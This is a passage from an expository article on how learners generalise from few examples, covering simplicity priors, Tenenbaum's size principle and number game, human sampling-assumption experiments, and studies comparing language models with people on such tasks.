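Within the training range, the two models perform equally well. This agrees with the Occam bound, because a model that reads everything can imitate the recursive one with a description longer by a constant factor. Beyond that range, the accuracy of the model that reads the whole trace soon falls to about that of guessing a digit. The recursive model's accuracy declines only on the longest traces, where some individual subproblems are also longer than any in training. Excluding those expressions raises its score in the last row from 76.4 to 85.0 percent.

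Because both models learn a separate set of numbers for each position in their input, the model that reads whole traces had little or no practice with positions beyond the limit. That alone could explain much of the drop, so these figures don't show that a shortcut caused the failure.

A further set of tests is better evidence, because Yang and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves. In one, every training expression had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), and they chose Y so that the answer always equalled Z. If Z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which ends in 1, and Y is 2, so the answer is 3. A model with access to the whole trace can copy the 3 from an earlier line. In the test, they changed Y to break this match. With Y = 5, for example, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The model that had access to whole traces was perfect on the training distribution, but on the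 changed expressions it was right 7.0 percent of the time, and 92.7 percent of its answers matched Z. The recursive model, which had no access to Z when it gave the final answer, was right 87.3 percent of the time.

In another test, the answer was true or false, and in training it matched whether the answer's position in the trace was even or odd. When the researchers reversed that link, the model that read whole traces was right only 9.7 percent of the time. A model guessing at random would have scored about 50 percent. Across six such tests, the model that read whole traces scored between 0.3 and 14.7 percent, while the recursive model scored between 86.0 and 99.7 percent.

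The planted tests are strong evidence that these models relied on misleading context, but weaker evidence that they did so because the misleading rules were shorter, since the researchers did not measure the length of what each model had learned. The recursive model also benefited from its designers' knowledge that only the subproblem matters. Similarly, a learner shown only the last digit of each number would have to treat 9^999 like 19 and accept it, which is correct if the teacher meant all odd numbers but not if the teacher had an upper limit in mind.

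### The case for extrapolating the simplest theory

A learner that has to answer about 9^999 must rely on something besides the labels, and simplicity may be the most reasonable choice. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) develops this view. The researchers trained models on strings that obey two rules at once, such as a block of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave the models openings that already break one rule. For example, "bbaab" breaks the rule that a's come first, but adding one "a" makes the numbers equal. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, balanced the letters for 66 percent of such openings, compared with 15 percent by chance. It did no better than chance on two simpler languages that require telling even from odd counts.

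Mészáros and colleagues adapt a theory of prediction by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff to define how a model should continue such an opening. An ideal learner considers every computable process that could have produced the training data. It gives each process an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process, and multiplies that by the probability the process assigns to the data. It then averages the processes' predictions for the continuation in proportion to the resulting weights. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the theory serves as a standard for judging practical methods.

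In Solomonoff's original setting, enough data make the choice of initial weights unimportant, but this is no longer true in the adapted version. If two processes agree on everything the training source can produce, the data multiply both weights by the same amount, so their ratio never changes. Mészáros and colleagues accept this and choose weights that favour short programs so that the learner will extrapolate simple explanations.

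The theory assumes that one computable process handles both familiar and unfamiliar cases. In the number example, the same teacher with the same concept in mind would answer about 9^999. This assumption is plausible but rules out very little, because "todd" is also a single process, one that changes its answers at 1,000. The more important assumption is that each extra bit makes a process half as likely, with bits counted on a particular machine. If the world often produces processes that are long on that machine, the ideal learner will extrapolate badly and with great confidence.

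Chen and colleagues argue for simplicity without using probabilities. They prove that if the teacher's rule has at most a given complexity, no learner can guarantee finding it from shorter examples than a learner that returns the simplest consistent rule. This is an advantage, but the theorem holds for every measure of complexity, so a learner that counts "todd" as simple is just as optimal by its own measure.

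Other support comes from experiments in which favouring shortness led to the right general rule. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that handled a formal language perfectly and let a search process alter them. When the search minimised the length of the network plus the length of the data as the network encodes them, it kept the perfect network for a's followed by equally many b's, at 139 bits. With no penalty except a cap on size, the search moved to a 430-bit network whose score on test strings was 13 percent worse than the best possible. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) had found that the correct solution for one simple language is an optimum when the goal is to minimise description length, but not under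 the usual training goals.

This is the same kind of pattern as 0^n1^n, where a list could be shorter than the general rule, but the training data now contain too many strings for a list to be shorter. Abudy and colleagues also drew their test strings from the grammar that produced the training data, so their result is about rare cases inside the support. It shows that short descriptions protect against memorising, as the Occam bound would suggest, but it is not evidence about numbers like 9^999.

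In the toy language, the ideal learner starts with the same 8,192 to 1 preference for "all odd numbers" over "odd numbers between 3 and 19", and seeing more labelled numbers between 3 and 19 will never change that ratio. If one in ten of the teachers who give such answers means the narrower rule, the ratio should be nine to one. The learner could correct it only by finding out what teachers tend to mean or by asking about a number outside the range.

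## How randomly drawn positive examples favour narrower rules

Examples between 3 and 19 are more informative if the teacher draws them at random from the concept than if the teacher only labels them. Four random draws from the odd numbers up to 100 would all be below 20 only about once in 625 tries, whereas four draws from the odd numbers between 3 and 19 always would be. Four such draws are therefore evidence for the narrower rule.

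When positive examples are random draws from a concept, rules that fit them all and cover fewer cases become more probable than broader ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle* in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* applies the principle to a game with the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A short computer program accepts some of them and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few numbers drawn at random from those the program accepts, and has to judge which others it would accept.

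The learner starts with a *prior*, p(h), which is the probability it gives to each rule h before seeing any examples. It then works out the *likelihood*, which is how probable the examples would be if h were the right rule. If h accepts |h| numbers and each is equally likely to come up, a particular one comes up with probability 1/|h|. For n independent draws, written X, the likelihood is

p(X | h) = 1/|h|^n if h accepts all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't.

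The *posterior*, p(h | X), is the probability of a rule h given the examples X. It equals the rule's prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all rules. To judge a new number, the learner can add up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it, rather than settle on one rule.

Murphy's (2006) tutorial on Tenenbaum's work, *Bayesian concept learning*, uses the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two (leaving out 1), so these examples, if drawn at random, are almost 5,000 times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers".

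The likelihood alone would be a poor guide, though. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". Murphy relies on the prior to count against such unnatural rules. The prior also reflects background knowledge. If 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 come from an arithmetic rule, 400 seems more likely to belong than 1183, but if they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 seems more likely.

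### The calculation for 3, 5, 13 and 19

Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are random draws from a concept within 1 to 100. "Odd" has 50 members there and "odd from 3 to 19" has nine, so the likelihood favours the narrow rule by (50/9)^4, or about 953 to 1.

The prior may favour "odd" by even more. Say the learner gives half of its initial belief to "odd" and divides the rest equally among rules of the form "odd from a to b". There are 4,950 pairs of different endpoints, so "odd" starts 4,950 times as probable as any one of these rules. After the four examples, it still leads "odd from 3 to 19" by about 5 to 1. A fifth example inside the range, such as 11, raises the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow rule to 5,292 to 1, just enough to put that rule ahead. In the toy language for description length, where "odd" started with a lead of 8,192 to 1, it would take a sixth example to put the narrow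 rule ahead.

The rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" has an even higher likelihood, 24,414 times that of "odd". But there are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 100. If the learner divided a prior equal to that of "odd" equally among all those lists, "odd" would still be about 161 times as probable as this list. A learner using the size principle therefore doesn't go straight to memorising its examples, provided that its prior is spread thinly over the many possible lists.

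Tenenbaum's own version of the game has 5,083 possible rules. Some are mathematical properties, such as being odd, prime or a multiple of a small number, and the others are ranges of consecutive numbers. No rule combines the two, so "odd from 3 to 19" is not included. "Odd" and "prime" have the same prior. As there are 25 primes up to 100, the four examples would favour "prime" over "odd" by 16 to 1.

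### What averaging changes

After four examples, "odd" is the most probable single rule in the calculation above, so a learner that picked the most probable rule would accept 99. A learner that averages over the rules would probably reject it, because 246 of the range rules also fit the examples. These have a lower endpoint of 1, 2 or 3 and an upper endpoint from 19 to 100. Some, such as "odd from 2 to 20", cover exactly the same numbers as "odd from 3 to 19", and many others cover only slightly more. Each is less probable than "odd", but their combined probability is 3.7 times that of "odd".

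The posterior probability of "odd" is therefore only 21 percent. The probability that 99 is accepted is almost the same, since hardly any of the other probable rules include it. The probability is 64 percent for 23 and 100 percent for 7, which every remaining rule accepts. Averaging over the rules makes the probability decline gradually with distance, even though each rule has a sharp cutoff.

These figures depend on the even split in the prior. If the learner had initially given "odd" a probability of 90 percent instead of 50 percent, its final probability would be 71 percent.

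### When the learner chooses the numbers

None of this applies to the original example, because the Arbital learner chooses the numbers and the teacher only answers yes or no, so the teacher's concept doesn't affect which numbers come up. Once the learner has asked about 3, both "odd" and "odd from 3 to 19" predict a yes with certainty. Every consistent rule therefore has a likelihood of 1 and every other rule has a likelihood of 0, so only the prior can make one consistent rule more probable than another. Tenenbaum recommends this simpler likelihood when the learner, or a random process unconnected to the concept, picks the cases for a teacher to label.

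Psychologists call the two situations *strong sampling* (random positive examples) and *weak sampling* (cases chosen without regard to the concept and then labelled). Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, illustrates the difference with a scientist who knows of 20 kinds of animal, five of them mammals, and wonders whether all 20 have a certain property or only the mammals do. If the scientist picks an animal at random, gets a lion and finds that it has the property, the result is equally likely under both hypotheses. If instead somebody has already gathered all the animals with the property in one room, and the scientist sees one of them at random, the chance of seeing a lion is one in five if only mammals have the property and one in twenty if all the animals do, so seeing a lion favours the narrower hypothesis by 4 to 1.

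The table gives the probability, in percent, that a new number belongs to the concept. All three rows use the same rules and the same prior, which gives "odd" a probability of one half.

| What the learner has seen | 1 | 7 | 21 | 23 | 51 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random positive examples | 42 | 100 | 78 | 64 | 24 | 21 |
| The same four and a fifth, 11 | 29 | 100 | 67 | 47 | 7 | 6 |
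| Yes to the same numbers, chosen by the learner | 97 | 100 | over 99 | over 99 | 98 | 95 |

The figures in the last row are the same whether the learner has asked about four odd numbers or five, and the teacher's "no" answers don't change them. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are all small because the learner asked about small numbers, so their size is no evidence about the teacher's concept.

The standard setting of learning theory also uses weak sampling, so the size principle doesn't justify a narrow rule for a system trained that way, however many positive examples it sees.

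### Concepts with no largest member

The calculation also needs an upper limit on the numbers. Tenenbaum points out that the probabilities of drawing each member of a rule must add up to one. If the rule is all odd numbers without limit, and each is equally likely to be drawn, each probability would have to be zero. Any examples would then have zero likelihood under that rule, and every finite rule that fitted them would be more probable than "all odd numbers", whatever the prior.

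The problem arises even when the set of numbers is finite. If the game used the numbers from 1 to 1,000, "odd" would have 500 members, and the same four examples would favour "odd from 3 to 19" by about 9.5 million to 1. Dividing by the 499,500 possible ranges would still leave the narrow rule ahead by 19 to 1, whereas it was behind by 5 to 1 when the limit was 100. The choice between the rules therefore depends on a limit unrelated to the four examples, and there is no obvious limit for a concept that might include −1 and 9^999.

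One way to avoid this is to drop the assumption that every member is equally likely to come up. Suppose that a teacher who means "all odd numbers" picks each example from 3 to 19 with probability q, and that a teacher who means only the odd numbers from 3 to 19 names them in the same relative proportions. Then n examples from that range favour the narrow rule by a factor of 1/q^n. If all odd numbers up to 100 are equally likely, q is 9/50, and four examples give the 953 to 1 above. But people probably tend to think of small odd numbers. If q were 0.9, four examples would favour the narrow rule by only 1.5 to 1, and it would take 66 examples to pass 953 to 1.

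This version works for infinite concepts, but it makes the examples nearly useless for judging whether 9^999 belongs. Hardly anyone would name a number with 954 digits, even if the concept included it, so the absence of such numbers from the examples is very weak evidence that the concept excludes them. It would be stronger evidence if a teacher had chosen the examples to show how far the concept extends, because that teacher would have a reason to include a huge number.

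### Tenenbaum's experiment

In an experiment from Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis, eight people played the number game. On each trial they saw one or four examples, then rated how probable it was that each of 30 test numbers belonged to the same concept as the examples. There were three kinds of trials.

| Examples | Typical sets | How people rated the test numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 16; 60 | Similar ratings for most numbers, slightly higher for those like the example |
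| Four that fit a simple rule | 16, 8, 2, 64; 60, 80, 10, 30 | Near 1 if the number fitted the rule, near 0 if not |
| Four close together, with no simple rule | 16, 23, 19, 20; 60, 52, 57, 55 | Falling with distance, and below 0.5 more than about 2 or 3 beyond the outermost examples |

After seeing only the example 16, people rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87, so they considered both arithmetic properties and closeness to 16. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of ten and little else, although "multiples of five" and "even numbers" also fit. The size principle favours "multiples of ten" over "multiples of five" by 16 to 1 for those four examples. Tenenbaum says people prefer roughly the most specific rules that are still simple.

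The model reproduces all three patterns with a single method. "Powers of two" contains so many fewer numbers than "even numbers" that it gets most of the weight in the average, and the ratings become all-or-none. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the leading candidates are ranges of similar size, such as "16 to 23" and "15 to 24", so no single range gets most of the weight and the ratings fall gradually.

Tenenbaum compared the model's predictions with the ratings using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match. The full model scored 0.91. A version without the size principle, which treated all consistent rules as having the same likelihood, scored 0.74. Its predictions matched the ratings well after one example but didn't become sharper after four. A version without averaging, which always chose the smallest consistent rule, scored 0.47. Its predictions matched well when four examples fitted a simple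 rule and were too narrow otherwise. This version also left out the prior, so its low score isn't due only to the lack of averaging.

The experiment had only eight participants, and the full model has two numbers that Tenenbaum could adjust. The instructions also described the examples as random draws from the concept. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people reason when they believe the examples are random, but it doesn't show what they assume when nobody explains where the examples came from.

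### Do more examples make people more cautious?

The size principle predicts that people will generalise less far beyond the examples as they see more of them, even if the new ones lie within the same range. Tenenbaum tested this by showing six people between 2 and 50 dots on a screen. They were told that each dot was a randomly chosen healthy combination of insulin and cholesterol levels, and they had to guess the rectangle that contained all the healthy levels. They left a wider margin around the dots when the dots were more spread out, and a narrower margin when there were more dots. Always choosing the smallest rectangle around the dots would leave no margin, while a model without the size principle predicts the same margin every time.

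Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, found a similar effect with diseases. They asked 24 people to imagine training as vets and judge whether horses could catch a disease seen in certain other animals. People thought horses were less likely to be able to catch the disease after three cases in chimps than after one. The effect was small, but it also appeared for the other four species they tested this way.

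The effect was smaller still when nobody explained how the examples arose. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, showed 22 people temperatures at which a bacterium survives, and gave them similar problems about soil acidity and an animal's foraging hours. When extra examples did not extend one edge of the observed range, ratings for values beyond that edge fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. Ratings changed in the predicted direction for 17 of the 22 people.

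To describe such in-between behaviour, Navarro and colleagues suppose that each example is a random draw from the concept with probability θ, and otherwise carries no information about the concept's size. For numbers up to 100, the likelihood of one example that fits a rule is then (1 − θ)/100 + θ/|h|, where |h| is how many numbers fit the rule. The best-fitting values of θ varied widely from person to person, and leaned towards zero in two of the three problems. With θ = 1, the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 favour "odd numbers from 3 to 19" over "odd" by 953 to 1. The ratio falls to 266 to 1 with θ = 0.5, and to 11 to 1 with θ = 0.1.

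Such caution is often sensible, because real examples are rarely independent. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone whose first four beers contain 4.5 or 4.6 percent alcohol. If the beers were independent random draws, they would be strong evidence that all beers are about that strength. But two of the four are the same brand and all are Australian, so the drinker shouldn't be very surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent.

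Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle without adding examples, by examining whether features that few things share count for more when people judge how similar two things are. These features did count for more in 36 of 37 sets of words and photographs, although the strength of the relationship varied a great deal and often differed from what the size principle predicts. This is weaker evidence that people assume random sampling, because the same relationship can arise without that assumption. Peterson and Griffiths describe earlier work by Navarro and Perfors in which it arises simply because people learn features that group similar things together.

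### Do people notice how the examples were chosen?

If the model describes how people reason, their judgments should depend on where they think the examples came from. Gweon (2010) found signs of this in infants of about 15 months. When the infants had no cue to how someone had picked a sample, their inferences matched the assumption that it was made up of random positive examples, but they adjusted those inferences when they saw cues to the method.

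Results from adults are less clear. Fernbach asked 41 students whether "lions have this property" or "lions, tigers and house cats have this property" was the better argument that raccoons have it too. If the examples are drawn at random from animals with the property, the three cats should be the weaker argument, because they suggest that only cats have it. The students were more likely to reason this way if they read that the facts came from random pages of a book section listing only animals with the property than if they read that somebody had chosen the animals first and then checked them. Even in the first case, they didn't follow the size principle consistently.

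Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, ran a larger online experiment about bacteria. Some participants read that scientists had identified temperatures at which the bacteria survived, and others read that an automated process had tested various temperatures. The first group made narrower judgments. Increasing the number of examples from three to six made no significant difference when there was one type of bacteria, but judgments clearly narrowed in a follow-up with many more examples. Vong and colleagues take this to mean that people apply the size principle, but more cautiously than the model does.

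*Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence against a general size principle. People saw either four or twelve examples of a category, spread over the same range. When they saw only that category, the extra examples made them about 12 or 13 percentage points less likely to include items outside the range. When four examples of a second category were also on the screen, the extra examples had the opposite effect on people asked to choose between the two categories, who became about 7 points more likely to put an in-between item in the category with more examples. People who gave probability ratings showed no clear change.

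A further experiment with two categories varied the explanation for the extra examples. Participants who read that the computer had selected all the objects at random from a catalogue extended the larger category further. When participants read that a helpful teacher had chosen the eight additional examples from that category, the extra examples had no detectable effect. Neither explanation produced the narrowing that the size principle predicts when applied to each category separately. Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that seeing two categories leads people to assume weak sampling, but acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why. In *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch found that more varied contrasting examples made people less willing to extend a property that was common but not universal in a group, whether the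 sampling was strong or weak.

The Arbital learner also sees both positive and negative examples. If people treat the negative examples as a second category, more positive examples between 3 and 19 might not make them any more doubtful about 23, and might even make them more willing to accept it.

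## What language models and people infer from a few numbers

Language models and people sometimes give very different answers in the same number game. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 50 models with those of human participants on tasks from 258 psychology experiments. In one trial, people and models judged whether a computer program that had produced 15, 39 and 35 was likely to produce 41. Two of the 11 people said yes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each answered ten times and said yes every time. They always gave the same reason: "All previous numbers are odd integers, and 41 is also an odd integer."

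Wu and colleagues picked this trial for its large gap between the models' average answer and people's. Their ranking gave more weight to trials where people agreed with one another, and they call their examples illustrative rather than representative. Picking trials this way tends to exaggerate the gap. The sample was also only eleven people, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the share who would say yes runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Even the top of that interval is far below the models' 100 percent.

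The number 41 is just outside the range of the examples, so accepting it is weak evidence that a learner has adopted "all odd numbers". The Bayesian learner from the earlier calculation for 3, 5, 13 and 19 compares "odd" with rules of the form "odd from a to b". After 15, 39 and 35, it gives "odd" a probability of only about 40 percent. But it gives 41 a 92 percent probability of fitting the rule, because only rules that stop at 39 or 40 exclude it, so it would always accept 41 if it had to answer yes or no.

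Asking about 99 would have been more revealing, because this learner would probably reject it, while a learner that had settled on "odd" would accept it. The models' stated reason doesn't mention size, so it applies to 99 and 9^999 as well as 41.

People could also reject 41 for reasons unrelated to its size. The numbers 15, 35 and 39 are all products of smaller numbers, whereas 41 is prime. Of the 50 odd numbers up to 100, 25 are products of smaller numbers, so three random draws favour the narrower rule by 8 to 1 before the prior is taken into account. Some of the nine people who said no may have noticed this, but their answers don't show their reasons.

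### What one number tells an older model

The human answers come from *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016). It contains 272,700 yes-or-no answers from 606 people, who saw one to four example numbers and judged other numbers from 1 to 100. With 255 sets of examples, that is about 11 answers for each pairing of a set and a new number.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave all 255 sets to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it about every number from 1 to 100 and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted a version of Tenenbaum's model to the answers, in which an adjustable number, λ, sets the share of the prior that goes to arithmetic rules rather than to ranges of consecutive numbers.

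The best-fitting λ was 0.9 for people and 1.0 for o1-mini. This small difference matters because when λ is 1, ranges start with zero probability and no examples can raise it. Consistent with this, after seeing 10 and 3, people were gradually less willing to accept numbers farther from those examples, but o1-mini showed no such decline.

After a single example (15, 10 or 43), o1-mini mostly failed to generalise and accepted only that number. People also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with the example, such as being a multiple of five. With two examples far apart, o1-mini found rules, and with four it matched the unfitted Bayesian model about as well as people did.

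Bazigaran and Sohn also removed parts of the model to see which parts mattered. The table gives the average difference between each version's predictions and the actual answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, with fitted λ | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
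| Uses only the rule with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version in the last row, called *maximum likelihood*, fits o1-mini best and people worst. It always chooses the narrowest rule that contains the examples. When the only example is 15, that rule is the range containing only 15, so it rejects every other number. This describes well what o1-mini did with one number, but it's weaker evidence about how o1-mini arrived at its answers, because a model that inferred no rule from one example and answered no by default would give much the same answers.

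### Broad rules or narrow ones

The two studies seem to conflict. The newer models readily accepted 41 because it is odd, while o1-mini behaved most like a learner that picks the narrowest rule. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers and "odd" contains 50, so a maximum-likelihood learner would choose the range and reject 41.

The number of examples probably explains much of the conflict. On sets with one example, where o1-mini hardly generalised, maximum likelihood fits its behaviour substantially better than the baseline model does. With three examples, o1-mini relied on arithmetic rules, as the newer models did with 15, 39 and 35. Neither a λ of 1 nor maximum likelihood describes all of this behaviour, because a λ of 1 rules out ranges completely and maximum likelihood allows them. More simply, o1-mini accepted almost nothing new after one example and applied a rule after several.

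The number of examples a model needs may also depend on which ones it sees. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models read lists of words belonging to one concept. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the internal representation of a list quickly aligned with the one for "sport" if the list began with typical sports, but took several examples to do so if it began with less typical ones.

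Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) found in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* that the wording of the task also has a large effect. They used five older models and part of the same human dataset, and asked each question with three different prompts. The first contained only the question. The second began with two worked examples, each with a reason such as "the program seems to be producing odd integers". The third listed arithmetic properties of the example numbers and of the number in question. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

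| Model | Question only | Worked examples | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 38 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 59 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 12 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 78 | 79 |

For comparison, most people said yes in 24 percent of cases. When given only the question, the models showed little preference for the narrowest rule. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd and end in 3. People strongly favoured "ends in 3", but GPT-4o did so only when the prompt listed the numbers' properties. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because GPT-4o made almost no mistakes in a separate test of which numbers had which properties.

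Padmanabhan and colleagues considered 33 arithmetic rules but no rules based on ranges. Only "odd" fits 15, 39 and 35, and they left out sets that fit only one rule. A Bayesian learner limited to their list would be certain that 41 belongs. The newer models' answer therefore looks overconfident only if one thinks a program might produce numbers from a limited range.

Instructions can settle that point. Those in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which uses a different number puzzle, exclude rules about the numbers' "absolute magnitude", such as "all numbers above 50". Under those instructions, the size of 41 would be no reason to reject it. By contrast, the question in the trial with 15, 39 and 35 is whether 41 is "likely", and a person who thinks the program picks from 50 odd numbers might reasonably call any particular one unlikely. Wu and colleagues also asked models for a brief reason with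 each answer. This could favour rules that are easy to put into words, though they didn't test that.

It is harder to tell how much of these differences is due to the models' age. Bazigaran and Sohn found that other models of o1-mini's generation did worse. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and Llama 3 8B sometimes accepted nearly every number or none. Wu and colleagues found that larger and more recent models match people better overall. The best model's answers explained 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers in text experiments, while a second group of people's answers explained 93 percent. But among models with published sizes, release date made no clear difference to text results after they accounted for size.

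### Are concepts with short descriptions easier to learn?

If models tend to infer short rules, they should learn concepts with short descriptions more easily. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested this with an invented word, "bnik". They might tell a model in a prompt that there are 10 apples, that Alice has 3 of them and that she doesn't have bnik of the apples. After 10 positive and 10 negative examples, the model had to classify a new case. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from the prompt without changing its internal settings.

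Wang and colleagues measured a concept's length by counting the operations in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one, "less than half" needs two (a comparison and a multiplication) and "between 5 and 10" needs three. They sampled 18 concepts at each length from one to five and tested each with 1,000 prompts. Average accuracy fell from 83 to 66 percent for Gemma 2 9B and from 90 to 74 percent for the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The correlation between length and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96 across the four models. But each correlation rests on only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The psychologist Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that people also have more trouble with concepts that need longer formulas.

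Factors other than formula length also affect how well a model learns a rule. Wang (2025), in *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, found that another model, K2-65B, learned "more than" a given fraction better than "less than" the same fraction, although the two formulas are equally long. Wang points out that a different set of basic operations could make one formula longer than the other. Using such a set would restore the link between length and learning, but it would mean choosing the operations after seeing the result.

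These experiments show which concepts models learn easily, but they don't directly show which rule a model picks when two fit the examples. Wang and colleagues removed longer concepts that gave nearly the same answers as shorter ones, so that they could tell which concept a model had learned. But the odd-numbers problem arises when the examples fit more than one rule.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on prompts whose examples all fitted both a simple rule and a complex one. The examples were strings of five to seven zeros and ones. The simple rule was to copy the first digit, and the complex rule was to give whichever digit was more common in three chosen positions. The two rules gave different answers for the final string. Over 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers followed the simple rule. When the examples fitted only the complex rule, its answers agreed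 more with that rule.

This is better evidence of a preference for simplicity than the answers about 41. Each of the two rules gives a one for exactly half of all strings, so the model wasn't just choosing the broader or narrower rule. But the first digit is also the most conspicuous, so a habit of copying it would produce the same result.

### Where the preference may come from

Deora and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, which let them control the training data. In some training sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it, while in others it depended on the previous three. The second kind includes the first as a special case, because a rule that can use three symbols can also ignore two of them. When the networks were given a new sequence of the simpler kind, they predicted the next symbol from the previous one alone.

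A Bayesian learner would do the same even if it thought both families equally likely at the start. For a sequence X of T symbols drawn from an alphabet of V, the probability of X under the family that looks back s symbols is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (log-probability under the best-fitting rule) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T.

On a long sequence of the simpler kind, both families fit about equally well, so the last term determines which is favored. With three symbols, this term is 3 log T for the simpler family and 27 log T for the more flexible one. After 300 symbols, the simpler family is favored by a factor of about 10^59. This resembles the size principle, because the flexible family can produce many more kinds of sequence and so gives less probability to each.

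The preference disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained networks only on the more complex sequences, and those networks kept using three symbols even when one was enough. At least in this setting, networks preferred the simpler explanation only if they had trained on simple cases too. A large language model may favour "odd" for a similar reason, since the people who wrote the number puzzles in its training data usually had a short answer in mind.

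### Is it better to hedge as people do?

Wu and colleagues describe people as hedging between rules and similarity, and the models as committing to the first compact rule that fits. The trial marks no answer as correct, so it can't show which approach is better. It also doesn't show that any individual hedged, because each person answered yes or no. The 18 percent could come from two people who were sure of yes and nine who were sure of no.

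Repeated answers are an even poorer measure of a model's uncertainty, because a model with 92 percent confidence in "yes" may still answer "yes" every time. Across the experiments, Claude Opus's repeated answers varied 10 percent as much as people's, and GPT-5.2's 72 percent as much. Models did much better when Wu and colleagues asked them to predict how a group of people would respond. On the text experiments, the median difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and people's fell from 0.29 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore predict fairly well how people would disagree, even when its own answers don't show that disagreement.

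Copying people's mix of answers wouldn't necessarily make a learner more accurate. Suppose 41 belongs in 18 percent of cases like this one. A learner that said yes at random 18 percent of the time would be wrong in about 30 percent of cases, while one that always said no would be wrong in only 18 percent. Hedging helps when the learner can state a probability, because someone who hears "18 percent" can consider how bad each kind of mistake would be.

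How the sets were made partly supports both sides. According to Bazigaran and Sohn, the 255 sets came from 79 concepts, which the dataset's designers built by applying formulas to categories such as odd numbers, squares and primes. None of those categories is a limited range, so someone who knew this would have less reason to reject 41 for being too large, which favours the models. But many formulas produce only some of the odd numbers. Doubling a prime and adding one, for example, gives 15, 35 and 39 (from 7, 17 and 19) but never 41. Only 15 numbers up to 100 fit this rule, so the three examples favour it over "odd" by 37 to 1 before the prior is taken into account. If the designers used a formula like that, the people who said no were right, although they probably didn't have such a formula in mind.

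Wu and colleagues argue that better reasoning alone doesn't explain why models differ from people. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages are reasonable evidence against a general claim that the models are superior, but we can learn little from them about 41, because there is no agreed answer to score.

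A learner that can ask questions can test how far its rule extends instead of guessing. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) builds on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence, and people who had a narrower rule in mind could find their mistake only by trying triples that their rule excluded. Similarly, a learner that believes the concept is "odd from 15 to 39" has to ask about a number it would reject, such as 99, to find out that the concept is broader.

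## Which feature a trained network relies on when several fit

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by *gradient descent* starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. This procedure does not compare the lengths of candidate rules or include any instruction to prefer simple ones, but the networks it produces usually follow fairly simple rules. The two main explanations for this simplicity bias are that simple functions fill more of the space of possible weights and that training reaches them earlier.

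### Random weights and simple functions

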